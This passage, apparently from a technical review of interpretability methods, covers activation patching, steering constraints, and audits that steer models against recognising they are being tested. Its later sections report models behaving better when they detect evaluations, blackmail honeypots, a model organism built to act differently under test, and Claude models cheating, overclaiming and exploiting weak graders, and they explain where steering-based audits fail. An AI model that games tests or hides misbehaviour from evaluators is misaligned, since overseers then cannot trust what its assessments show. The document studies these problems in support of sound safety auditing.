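Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one direction excluded, 49 of restricted DAS's 154 successes on agreement (32 per cent) and 10 of its 71 on pronouns (14 per cent) had an HPC-L above 1. With four excluded, the counts were 47 of 155 (30 per cent) and 8 of 69 (12 per cent). All of these cases came from interventions at the final token in layer 20. Ordinary DAS at the same location produced 2 such cases in 808 successes, and the untrained interventions produced none. In the most extreme cases, clamping removed about six times a typical natural logit difference.

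Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because nobody knows the right answer for them. HPC-S stayed below 1 for all of them, so the interventions drove neurons the model normally uses beyond their usual range. The interventions also produced unusually large logit differences, which allows a less worrying reading, that restricted DAS pushed the model's own mechanism too hard. Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that the usual training objective rewards effects larger than the network itself produces. If an intervention gives three times the natural logit difference and clamping halves that difference, HPC-L is 1.5, but the answer stays the same. To tell the two readings apart, a researcher would have to check how many answers changed back under clamping.

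Liu and Chen add that the candidates were 2.5 to 7 times further from the natural surface than whole-state patches at the same location. This is weak evidence that the candidates used the wrong mechanism, because a whole-state patch inserts an activation from a real run and should be close to the natural states. Ordinary DAS would be a better comparison.

### What the reassuring result rules out

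Finding almost no suspicious cases means little unless the check can detect them. Liu and Chen therefore applied the same threshold to interventions that had succeeded through the wrong mechanism in the models with planted pathways. It flagged 80 to 94 per cent of those that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range pathways.

On the pronoun task in Pythia-6.9B, the check flagged about 1 of 346 successes that used a wrong mechanism through in-range pathways. At that rate, it would flag only about two of the 780 successes of restricted DAS on this task, even if all of them depended on an in-range pathway. Finding none is therefore almost no evidence against unnatural combinations of in-range activations, though it is good evidence against pathways that push single neurons out of range.

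The clamping test also depends on which text is used to define a neuron's natural range. Liu and Chen took the ranges from the same templated prompts on which they intervened. A value outside a neuron's range on sentences about keys and cabinets might still occur in ordinary text on another subject. In that case, the value would be a good reason to question whether the neuron takes part in agreement on these prompts, but not to conclude that the unmodified model never produces it.

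Clamping is itself an intervention, so later layers may compensate for it or behave abnormally because of it. In either case, the drop in logit difference is a poor estimate of how much the pathway contributed. The test also requires the model to choose between known answers, because it compares each intervention with natural runs that gave the same answer. It has no obvious equivalent for a long free-form reply.

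The evidence comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters, nearly all without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0 of 591 successes in the base version and 1 of 599 in the instruction-tuned version had an HPC-L above 1. But the prompts were plain text to complete, not conversations, so the trial doesn't show how the model behaves in a chat. For the two largest models, the researchers checked only every other layer among the later layers.

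HPC clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions. It could therefore miss many of the learned effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found where whole-state patching had no reliable effect. Most of those effects were too small to change an answer, so they don't contradict the low rates in Liu and Chen's check. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that attention carried less of the learned effect on agreement, one of Liu and Chen's two main tasks, than on some other grammatical tasks.

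A few such effects are large and do not depend much on attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a learned direction at the last word of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". At layer 12, this patch produced 49 per cent of the effect that changing the input had on the output. Patching the whole state at the same place produced at most about 4 per cent, and holding attention fixed removed only 12 per cent of the learned direction's effect. Clamping the later neurons might explain this case, but it could easily miss an effect that runs through attention. A learned direction may therefore pass one of these tests and still fail the other.

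## Keeping interventions close to natural states

The tests in the previous section check whether a successful intervention worked through the wrong mechanism. Researchers can also try to prevent this problem by keeping the altered state close to natural ones. When they remove a component, they can do this through their choice of replacement value, as in resampled and optimal ablation. For learned directions and steering, they can penalize unnatural states during the search, correct the altered state afterwards, or move it along a path fitted to natural activations.

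### A training target made from natural states

When DAS swaps a variable, the hypothesis specifies the value that every variable should have afterwards. Grant and colleagues collect natural activations from inputs where the variables have those values, and average them. They call the average a counterfactual latent vector, h_CL. Suppose the hypothesis has two variables, the grammatical number of the subject and that of the nearer noun. If we patch a plural subject into "The author near the senators", the target is the average activation over sentences in which both nouns are plural.

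The counterfactual latent loss for a patched state ĥ is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½(ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖‖h_CL‖)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. The search minimises L_DAS + εL_CL, where L_DAS is the usual DAS loss on the output and ε is a weight the researcher chooses.

Grant and colleagues added this loss to the published DAS experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, one of the three cases in which they had measured divergence. Few inputs in the dataset had exactly the required values because the task involves continuous quantities, so the researchers generated a new input for each patch to supply its target. For small ε, the Earth Mover's Distance between patched and natural states fell, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Some of the original divergence was therefore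 not needed for the effect on the output.

They tested a second version of the loss, which compares only the patched subspaces with the target, and used it without L_DAS. The test used artificial data and a small network trained to sort points on a two-by-five grid into ten classes. Each point also had 16 values of pure noise. The Earth Mover's Distance along the two meaningful dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy was similar (99.9 per cent and 99.7 per cent, respectively). This accuracy is better evidence than a normal DAS success because the search did not optimize for correct outputs.

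Grant and colleagues then divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained alignments on one group and tested them on the other. Alignments trained with the new loss transferred better. Over 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the other group. The slope was −0.34, so reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point. The runs used three different combinations of losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the runs.

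The loss is calculated from the patched state alone, which limits what it can prevent. In the small network with hidden units u₁, u₂ and u₃, if the target is the class-A average, the loss is the same for B₁ + δ, which depends on the hidden pathway, and for B₂ + δ, which doesn't. Moving either state all the way to the target would minimise the loss but undo the flip, because the network assigns that average to class B. Grant and colleagues write that minimising divergence "only reduces the risk surface".

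### Penalising unusual activity in later layers

Liu and Chen apply their penalty to the computation after the patch. They fit a flat surface to each later layer's feed-forward activations in natural runs that give the desired answer. During the DAS search, they add to the loss five times the average relative distance between the patched run's activations and these surfaces, so a direction that drives a planted pathway raises the loss.

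They tried this on GPT-2 small, with the patch at layer 2 and the planted pathways in layer 4. The table gives the results for the pronoun task. "Through pathways" is again the share of successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference.

| Pathway | DAS: success rate | DAS: through pathways | With penalty: success rate | With penalty: through pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
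| Silent | 98% | 98.5% | 87% | 4.5% |
| Hijack | 94% | 100% | 88% | 4.7% |
| Distributed | 96% | 100% | 89% | 4.5% |
| In-range | 90% | 0% | 88.5% | 0% |

With silent pathways, only about 1.5 per cent of all attempts succeeded without relying mainly on the pathways. The penalty raised this to 83 per cent. A direction that worked by other means had already been available, but nothing in ordinary DAS favoured it. Liu and Chen conclude that the penalised direction uses the model's own computation, but the label shows only that the direction does not rely mainly on the pathways they planted.

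The last row doesn't show whether the penalty works against in-range pathways, because DAS didn't use them in this experiment even without the penalty. The agreement task doesn't show this either, since at most 2.3 per cent of DAS's successes there relied mainly on planted pathways without the penalty. The task does suggest that the penalty does little harm to success rates when the search is already using another route, as rates on agreement changed by between −3 and +10 percentage points.

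The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, which is not allowed to use the directions most likely to carry the genuine information. On the pronoun task, the penalty lowered its success rate from 52.5 to 41 per cent with silent pathways, from 66 to 17 per cent with hijack pathways, and from 34.5 to 30 per cent with distributed ones. But 92 to 100 per cent of the remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways. This is to be expected, because a penalty discourages the use of a pathway without preventing it. If the search can't reach the genuine information, a penalised pathway may still be the best one available. Liu and Chen therefore warn against trusting restricted searches even with the penalty, which they have tested only on GPT-2.

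### Correcting a steered state with a diffusion model

Both losses apply while a researcher is searching for a direction. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead correct the activation after steering, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic data, on one billion activations from ordinary web text. Each diffusion model models activations from the middle layer of one Llama model.

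During training, they mix a natural activation z with random noise n:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tn

At t = 0 the mixture is the original activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The diffusion model learns to predict n − z, the direction from the activation to the noise, and following that direction backwards removes the noise. To correct a steered activation, the researchers mix it with noise at t = 0.5 and remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides details of the steered state, and the diffusion model replaces them with details typical of natural activations. A larger t allows more correction but preserves less of what steering added.

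Luo and colleagues checked the diffusion model by generating activations from pure noise and measuring their Fréchet distance from real activations. This distance compares the averages and covariances of two sets. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the distance from real activations was 5.93 for generated activations and 6.91 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. Two samples of real activations were 2.60 apart. The learned distribution is closer to the real one than the reconstructions are, but not identical to it. The measure also can't detect an unusual combination of values unless it affects the averages or covariances.

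The correction itself also affects the model's predictions. It raised the Llama model's loss on text by 0.051 when applied to natural activations, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder. A researcher who corrects a steered run should therefore compare it with an unsteered run that received the same correction.

The correction clearly improved steering. Luo and colleagues tested it on 500 autoencoder features, three personality traits and positive sentiment, with a language model grading how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. At equal fluency, the corrected text expressed the concept more strongly, which merely weakening the steering would not have achieved. This supports the view that unnatural states cause some of the damage from strong steering. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, though the text could still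 be poor. In one example, the correction allowed an "evil" vector to be applied at strength 3 instead of 2 with the same fluency score, but that score was only 34 out of 100.

The diffusion model processes each token position separately, so it can't detect conflicts between positions, such as those that whole-state patching can create. Its only information about the original prompt is what survives in the noisy activation, so it may produce a natural state that has lost some detail of that prompt.

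### Whether the correction lasts

A corrected state affects the next output, which becomes part of the input for later steps. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tested whether the correction still helps over repeated steps. They trained the same kind of diffusion model on activations from ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and steered ESM-2 towards higher or lower hydrophobicity, electric charge or instability. In each of 30 rounds, they resampled a random tenth of the sequence, with or without the correction.

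A single correction made a steered activation typical again, as measured by the diffusion model's own loss. It also strengthened the effect on the property, so weaker steering was enough to change it. But when Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished sequences back into ESM-2, the activations were no more typical with the correction than without it. A separate model also predicted the proteins' folded structures with similar, mediocre confidence whether or not the correction was used.

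They attribute the poor folding to how much of each protein the procedure rewrites, not to the diffusion model. Text generation doesn't repeatedly rewrite random tokens, so the result may not apply to language models. The result does show that correcting every state during generation doesn't always produce an ordinary output. The final activations came from an unmodified run on a real input, and they were atypical because the sequence was atypical.

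### Steering along a curve

Another approach fits a curve or curved surface to natural activations and steers along it, so no correction is needed. In the experiment on days of the week, Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities and used it to measure how far the steered outputs were from natural ones, summing the distance along each path.

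| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the outputs were 2.8 times closer to the natural curve when steering followed the activation curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* found a similar benefit for predictions that form a bell curve over numbers. Steering along the fitted path moved the centre of the predictions while keeping their width close to its usual value.

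Wurgaft and colleagues also did the reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was. On a measure where 1 is an exact match (R²), these paths scored 0.77 for days of the week and the line scored 0.42. For ages, the scores were 0.47 and 0.24. Natural outputs are therefore a useful guide to natural states, but the imperfect match suggests that other states can produce almost the same outputs.

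This method requires a concept whose structure the researcher already knows, such as the order of the days of the week. In language models, Wurgaft and colleagues tested only next-token predictions, and they left concepts such as refusal and flattery to future work. They also changed answers directly and did not test intermediate steps in a computation. The points between two averages are interpolated, so there may not be any prompt that produces them.

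*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) fits a curved surface without a known order, using kernel principal component analysis, which maps activations into a space where some curved structure becomes straight. The method steers in that space, maps the result back, and adds the part of the original activation that the surface did not capture. On artificial data with strong curvature, it stayed about three times closer to the surface than straight-line steering.

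The results on language models were mixed. In two models with at most 4 billion parameters, the curved method had a larger effect than the straight line in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions about behaviour. For Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight line. On open-ended writing, it did better in three comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. In the same Llama model, it raised the rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for the straight line. These comparisons measure the strength of the effect, and a larger effect doesn't show that the states were more natural. The results on artificial data can't show that for language models either.

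### Side effects compared with prompting

Even a natural-looking state can have unwanted effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, measuring language quality, general abilities and safety as well as the intended effect. No activation steering method had a stronger intended effect than the main prompting method without greater overall side effects.

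Their comparison left out the diffusion correction and the two curve-fitting methods but included FLAS, which moves activations along a path set by a learned flow. That description does not imply that the path stays close to natural states. The table gives results for the smaller Gemma model, with each method at the strength that gave its best combined score. All changes are measured on scales from 0 to 2.

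| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of fluency, English | Gain in concept, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

FLAS made the model's output express the concept far more strongly than the difference of averages did, and it reduced fluency less, but the answers strayed from the question more often. FLAS also lost more than half of its effect in other languages. Fluent text is therefore not enough to show that an intervention has left the rest of the computation unchanged, and researchers who constrain their interventions also need to measure relevance and other abilities.

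### Tests that a strict constraint would forbid

Requiring the altered states at all token positions in a layer to match those from some ordinary prompt would rule out hidden pathways completely, because the rest of the run would be identical to the run on that prompt. But the researcher could then have run that prompt instead. Interventions are useful largely because they let researchers change one value without changing others that vary with it on natural inputs.

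Such a constraint can hide errors, as the two-input network from the first section shows. The false hypothesis that h₁ stores the first input failed only one of its sixteen swaps. That swap produced the hidden state (0.60, 0.94), which no input produces, so a rule that allowed only natural states would have excluded it. All four inputs have different values of h₁, so the rule would have left only the four swaps in which base and source are the same, and the false hypothesis would have passed all of them.

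In that network, naturalness is more useful for choosing between hypotheses. Swaps along the correct, rotated coordinate always give natural states, whereas twelve of the sixteen swaps of h₁ do not. This is a reason to prefer the rotated coordinate, though the unnatural swaps are still worth running.

A looser constraint allows more informative tests but loses the guarantee, and it can even exclude results that should be kept. On the pronoun task in Liu and Chen's benchmark, successes that used a wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones, so discarding the most distant results would tend to remove genuine successes first.

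## Audits that steer a model to see how it would behave in use

Some safety auditors steer a model against evaluation awareness and use the result to predict what the unmodified model would do in use. They do this because it is hard to write a test that a model can't distinguish from real use.

### Why auditors suppress recognition of a test

Many tests for misaligned behaviour are honeypots, scenarios designed to give a model the opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In one scenario from a set of tests called Agentic Misalignment, the model reads emails that give it the chance to blackmail someone. If the model recognises that it is being tested, a good result may show only that it behaves well in tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, found low rates of deception but couldn't rule out that the model's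 awareness of being tested partly explained them.

Reading what a model writes isn't enough to tell whether it has recognised a test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, interpretability tools revealed that Claude Mythos recognised tests and changed its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The same post says that METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment.

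Suppose that steering a model against recognition of a test raises its rate of blackmail in a honeypot from 2 to 10 per cent. To treat 10 per cent as the rate in real use, an auditor has to assume that the vector removed the recognition itself, not only the model's tendency to mention it. The auditor also has to assume that the vector changed nothing else that affects blackmail, such as the model's assessment of how harmful blackmail is. Finally, the steered model has to behave as the unsteered model would if the prompt contained no signs of a test. Those signs are still in the prompt, and later layers can pick them up again through attention, so the run may combine evidence of a test with an internal signal that there is none. Patching creates similar conflicts when it mixes two prompts.

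Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered state, so the auditor has to argue that this state leads to the same behaviour as a natural one. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises the possibility that a model could detect the steering and take it as a sign of a test. Even if every assumption holds, the 10 per cent applies only to this scenario and does not measure how often such a scenario arises in use.

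Auditors can't assume that suppressing a model's recognition of tests will make its behaviour worse, either. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes steering several open models towards and away from test awareness. Steering towards awareness made them carry out more harmful tasks when the tasks were hypothetical, possibly because models treat a request as less harmful when it appears to be an exercise. On tasks from real data, the effect varied between models, and steering away from awareness doubled the number of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out.

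### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered the model against evaluation awareness as part of its alignment assessment. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These features were also active when the model read the blackmail emails.

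According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a commentary by a researcher who was working on the same technique, the researchers made steering vectors in two ways. Some vectors were the directions of autoencoder features related to evaluations. Others came from contrastive pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether they introduce what follows as fiction or as a real scenario. Steering with these vectors made Sonnet 4.5 state less often that it was being tested and, in some cases, show misaligned behaviour more often.

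Both kinds of vector could affect more than whether the model recognises a test. A feature for AI safety may be active because the model recognises signs of a test, but it may also encode information about behaviour that safety researchers consider wrong. Suppressing it could then increase misbehaviour even in a model that never recognised a test. The contrast between fiction and reality has a different problem, because fiction also occurs in real use, such as when a user asks for help with a novel. A model that treats a scenario as real may also treat the stakes as higher.

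Misbehaviour rose in only some cases. If a vector lowers stated awareness without raising misbehaviour, then lowering stated awareness isn't enough to cause the rise. The vectors that raised misbehaviour may have removed more of the model's unstated awareness, or they may have changed something else.

Sonnet 4.5's training gives some reason to believe that recognising tests affected its behaviour. Anthropic had trained it on prompts resembling honeypots, so the model could have learned to behave well whenever it noticed signs of one. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced these prompts with ordinary conversations, including some in which the user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution.

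When Anthropic steered Opus 4.5, stated awareness of being tested fell again, but the rate of misaligned behaviour hardly changed. Hua tentatively suggests that the new training made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. If so, the two results support the use of steering, because steering revealed a dependence only in the model whose training encouraged it. However, the models differ in many other ways, and steering may not have removed Opus 4.5's unstated awareness of being tested.

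Hua wanted Anthropic to suppress the model's stated awareness of being tested further, perhaps to zero, by steering at several layers instead of only a middle one. A commenter objected that the vector might make the model less willing to say controversial things, or less able to notice what influences its decisions, while it still recognizes the test. Hua replied that stated and unstated awareness should fall together if the vector comes from descriptions of tests and real situations, and not from examples of a model mentioning a test. This makes the commenter's explanation less likely, but only measuring unstated awareness could rule it out.

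Anthropic also steered Opus 4.5 on tests in which it hadn't mentioned being tested, which at least checks whether recognising a test without saying so affects its behaviour. Hua noticed that some of the results were based on fewer than 100 responses and wondered whether the missing ones had been excluded as incoherent. Dropping incoherent responses can distort a rate. If 10 of 100 unsteered responses are misaligned, and steering leaves 9 misaligned responses among 60 coherent ones, the rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent although the number of misaligned responses has fallen. Reporting incoherent responses as a separate category avoids the problem.

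### A model whose deployed behaviour is known

With Claude, nobody knows the right answer to check a steered result against. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a model organism for which they do know the right answer. The behaviour they chose was writing type hints, which are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds.

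The researchers trained the model in two steps. First they continued its pretraining on documents about the model. Some described it as writing type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. Others described it as recognising a particular cue that appears only during tests. Then they used expert iteration, which meant sampling many responses, keeping those with type hints in evaluation settings and training the model on them. The finished model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment.

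This order imitates one way the problem could arise unintentionally, in which a model learns facts about its own tests from text and later training rewards it for acting on them.

Hua and colleagues then steered the finished model on prompts that contained the cue, and it behaved as it did in deployment. They had computed the vector from the original model, before either training step. A vector computed after training might have contained the learned link between evaluation and type hints, and adding it could then have suppressed type hints directly, as a direction trained on the output would. The original model hadn't learned that link, so the vector more plausibly acts through a general representation of being evaluated, which the later training connected to type hints.

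The deployment vector might instead reduce type hints by favouring a casual style, since code that people write for real use might be more casual than code in tests. One could check this by training a second model organism that writes type hints only in deployment. Steering that model towards deployment should increase type hints, whereas a vector for casual style would still reduce them. Hua mentions that the project also steered models the other way, producing evaluation behaviour on deployment prompts, but a vector for style could also work in both directions.

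The experiment is good evidence that steering can recover deployed behaviour from a model that behaves differently when tested. It is less clear how far this extends to an audit of Claude. The model organism learned that one cue always signals a test, whereas Sonnet 4.5 seems to have learned many signs that a scenario is artificial during its training. Writing type hints is also a harmless habit that has little connection to the rest of a model's behaviour. Blackmail depends on what the model believes about its goals, the people involved and the consequences, and a steering vector could alter any of these beliefs.

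### Bookshelf vectors in GLM-5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used GLM-5, a large model with public weights, to repeat the steering experiments from Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. Smith describes the 2026 study in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article. The AISI team used the same contrastive pairs as Anthropic, added the vectors at every layer at once, and tested the model on the blackmail scenario.

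For comparison, the team made vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation or alignment. The vector from one pair, "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf", changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

The effect also depended on the sign of the steering vector. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and high rates of stated awareness. General damage to the model would not easily explain such opposite results, and the team had checked that the steered model could still solve mathematics problems and call software functions correctly. Those checks would detect a collapse in the model's abilities, but not a subtle loss of judgement in a long scenario.

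The bookshelf vector served its purpose as a control by revealing that a supposedly specific effect was not specific. Without it, the team might have attributed the whole change in blackmail to evaluation awareness. Smith instead treats the result as proof that unrelated vectors are a flawed baseline and suggests that laboratories give them less weight.

The bookshelf result could also support Anthropic's conclusion. The direction that stopped the blackmail also raised stated awareness of the test, so the vector, though not about evaluation, may have accidentally altered the model's recognition of the test, which then changed its behaviour. Alternatively, the vector may have changed both separately, or a model that isn't going to blackmail may be more likely to comment on the scenario. According to Smith, the team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation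 gaming, but considers the evidence too weak for confident safety claims.

One way to distinguish these readings is to remove the part of the bookshelf vector that points along the direction for evaluation. If v is the bookshelf vector and e is the evaluation direction, of length one, the remaining part is

v′ = v − (v · e)e

If v′ no longer affects blackmail, the original effect probably depended on e. If v′ still affects blackmail, the test is less conclusive, because later layers could turn v′ into a signal about evaluation. Gemma's later layers did something similar when they turned different injected concepts towards a shared direction.

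Other results were harder to interpret. The effect didn't always grow steadily with steering strength. One vector could lower both stated awareness and the rate of misaligned action among runs without stated awareness. The second drop can look like evidence against evaluation gaming even when total misaligned action rises, because lowering stated awareness changes which runs are in that group. Suppose 40 of 100 unsteered runs mention a test and none of those end in blackmail, while 30 of the other 60 do. After steering, only 10 runs mention a test, again with no blackmail, and 36 of the other 90 end in blackmail. The rate among runs without stated awareness falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but total blackmail rises from 30 runs to 36. Auditors therefore also need to report the rate over all runs.

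### Why random vectors make a weak baseline

A random vector of the same length as the evaluation vector is an easier control to make than the bookshelf sentences. It rarely has much effect, partly because later layers absorb it and partly because it has only a small component along any particular direction. In a space of d dimensions, that component is typically about 1/√d for a random unit vector, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, with 4,096 dimensions. A vector made from two real sentences is built from directions that the model uses, so it can easily have a much larger component along one that affects the model's behavior.

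Suppose the log-odds of blackmail change linearly with movement along some direction m. The unsteered rate is 10 per cent, and a random vector with a typical component of 0.016 along m shifts the log-odds by 0.1. A bookshelf vector of the same length happens to have a component of 0.2 along m, so it shifts the log-odds by 1.28.

| Vector added | Blackmail, positive sign | Blackmail, negative sign |
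|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Random | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Bookshelf | 28.6% | 3.0% |

Compared with the random vector, the bookshelf vector looks highly specific, although neither is related to blackmail. The example also reproduces the dependence on sign that the AISI team found, but not the effects that rose and fell with strength.

A comment on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes other experiments in which steering with a random vector left traits near the baseline, while vectors related to grading shifted several of them. The contrast with GLM-5 is probably due more to the choice of control than to differences between the models.

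Vectors from unrelated sentences are a fairer comparison, but one of them isn't enough. If the evaluation vector were no different in kind from k unrelated vectors, it would still have the largest effect with probability 1/(k + 1), which is one half for a single control and 5 per cent for nineteen. A larger effect than all nineteen controls is therefore reasonable evidence that the evaluation vector has a specific effect. If its effect falls in the middle of the group, as the GLM-5 result suggests can happen, it may still come from changing evaluation awareness, but the comparison provides no evidence of this.

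The number of sentence pairs used to compute each vector also matters. The difference between two sentences' activations reflects the intended contrast and any other differences between the sentences. If those other differences are independent across pairs, averaging over n pairs shrinks them by a factor of √n, so 100 pairs leave a tenth of what one pair would. Averaging doesn't remove unintended differences that all the pairs share, such as a link between fiction and low stakes.

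A comment on Hua's post proposes turning each of a set of real user requests into a very similar artificial test, so that the two prompts in a pair differ in little except whether they are a test. Hua thought that open models at the time were not capable enough to notice such subtle differences. If so, a vector made from these pairs could contain little about evaluation. For a model that does notice the differences, the pairs would be better than sentences about fiction.

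Steering with a vector made from two contrasting texts moves the model towards one and away from the other, so either could explain the effect. The commenter on automated grading asked whether the bad behaviour came from moving towards "automated grader" or away from "a human will review". To find out, they made a second vector for human grading, and suspected that both vectors share a direction for the presence of any grader. Steering towards human grading reduced misalignment in the blackmail tests. An auditor who contrasts evaluation with deployment faces the same ambiguity, which a neutral third text can help to resolve.

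### A disposition, a side effect or damage

Misbehaviour may rise under steering because the steering reveals a disposition that was hidden while the model recognised the test. The steering may instead have created the misbehaviour, by changing the model's goals or its sense of harm, or by driving a hidden pathway. Or it may have made the model less competent in general, and too confused to notice that an action is wrong. These explanations predict different results in further tests.

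| Further test | Hidden disposition | Behaviour created by steering | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated vectors | Little change, unless they also alter recognition | Similar changes are possible | Similar changes wherever damage is similar |
| Greater strength | Misbehaviour levels off once recognition is gone | Misbehaviour may keep rising, or reverse | Misbehaviour rises along with other errors |
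| Opposite sign | More recognition, with misbehaviour changing the other way | No fixed pattern | Errors rise in both directions |
| Realistic prompt without steering | The same misbehaviour appears | It need not appear | It need not appear |
| Comparable cases in real use | The same misbehaviour appears | It need not appear | It need not appear |

The rotation experiments on Gemma-2-9B showed that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. So besides matching lengths, auditors can adjust each control vector's strength until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the evaluation vector does. If the evaluation vector still causes more misbehaviour, general damage to the model is a poor explanation for the difference.

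Steering at several strengths helps to distinguish a hidden disposition from an effect of the vector itself. If steering reveals a disposition by stopping the model from recognising the test, misbehaviour should stop rising once that recognition is gone. Misbehaviour rates of 2, 8, 9 and 9 per cent at increasing strengths would fit this, while 2, 8, 20 and 41 per cent would suggest that the vector itself drives the misbehaviour. A plateau is imperfect evidence, since rescaling inside the model eventually makes the effect of any vector level off. The evidence is stronger if the model's stated awareness of the test and internal measures of recognition level off at the same strength.

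The AISI team also tried vectors that leave the model believing it is being tested but change what it thinks the test is for, such as capability instead of safety. Preliminary results suggested that these were at least as effective as suppressing the model's awareness of the test. Their clear advantage is that a model that believes it is in a capability test doesn't have to ignore the signs of a test in its prompt. But its behaviour there predicts its behaviour in ordinary use only if it treats capability tests like real work.

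Tests that rely on steering cannot show that the misbehaviour occurs in an unmodified run, but the tests in the last two rows of the table can, because they do not change the activations.

### Changing the prompt instead

The simplest check is to tell the model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot in which Claude models cheat on a task, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

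peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect. But it has an advantage over steering, because both runs use ordinary inputs and every internal state is one that a prompt produces. The comparison with Fable 5.1 also makes it unlikely that the added line would discourage cheating in any model.

The line could work without changing whether the model believes it is in a test. A model might already suspect this and read the line as a hint that someone is watching for cheating. The check also moves the model towards awareness, whereas an auditor wants to know what happens without any. The two are connected by

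baseline rate = q × (rate when aware) + (1 − q) × (rate when unaware)

where q is the share of ordinary test runs in which the model already recognises the test. If the added line makes every run aware and has no other effect, the rate when aware is 7 per cent. The rate when unaware is then 34 per cent if q is zero, 43 per cent if q is a quarter and 61 per cent if q is a half. An auditor could compare such an estimate with the result of steering against awareness. If they agreed, the steering would be much more credible, because the two methods have different weaknesses. If steering gave 90 per cent, something other than awareness would probably be contributing.

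peralice's other results show what a low score on honeypots can miss. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across a whole benchmark of honeypots, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. It seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The improvement was largely confined to flaws that looked like deliberate traps.

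In another method that doesn't alter activations, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue test transcripts by writing the user's next message. Hua reports that the simulated user sometimes said the conversation was a test, at least in obvious evaluations. This shows what the model predicts about the conversation without asking the assistant character, so it can support an internal sign of recognition that the assistant never mentions. It doesn't show whether the recognition affects what the assistant does.

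### What Anthropic reports about Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's more recent assessments rely on reading internal states as well as altering them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal states, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of this awareness because the model didn't always state it.

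An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it makes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

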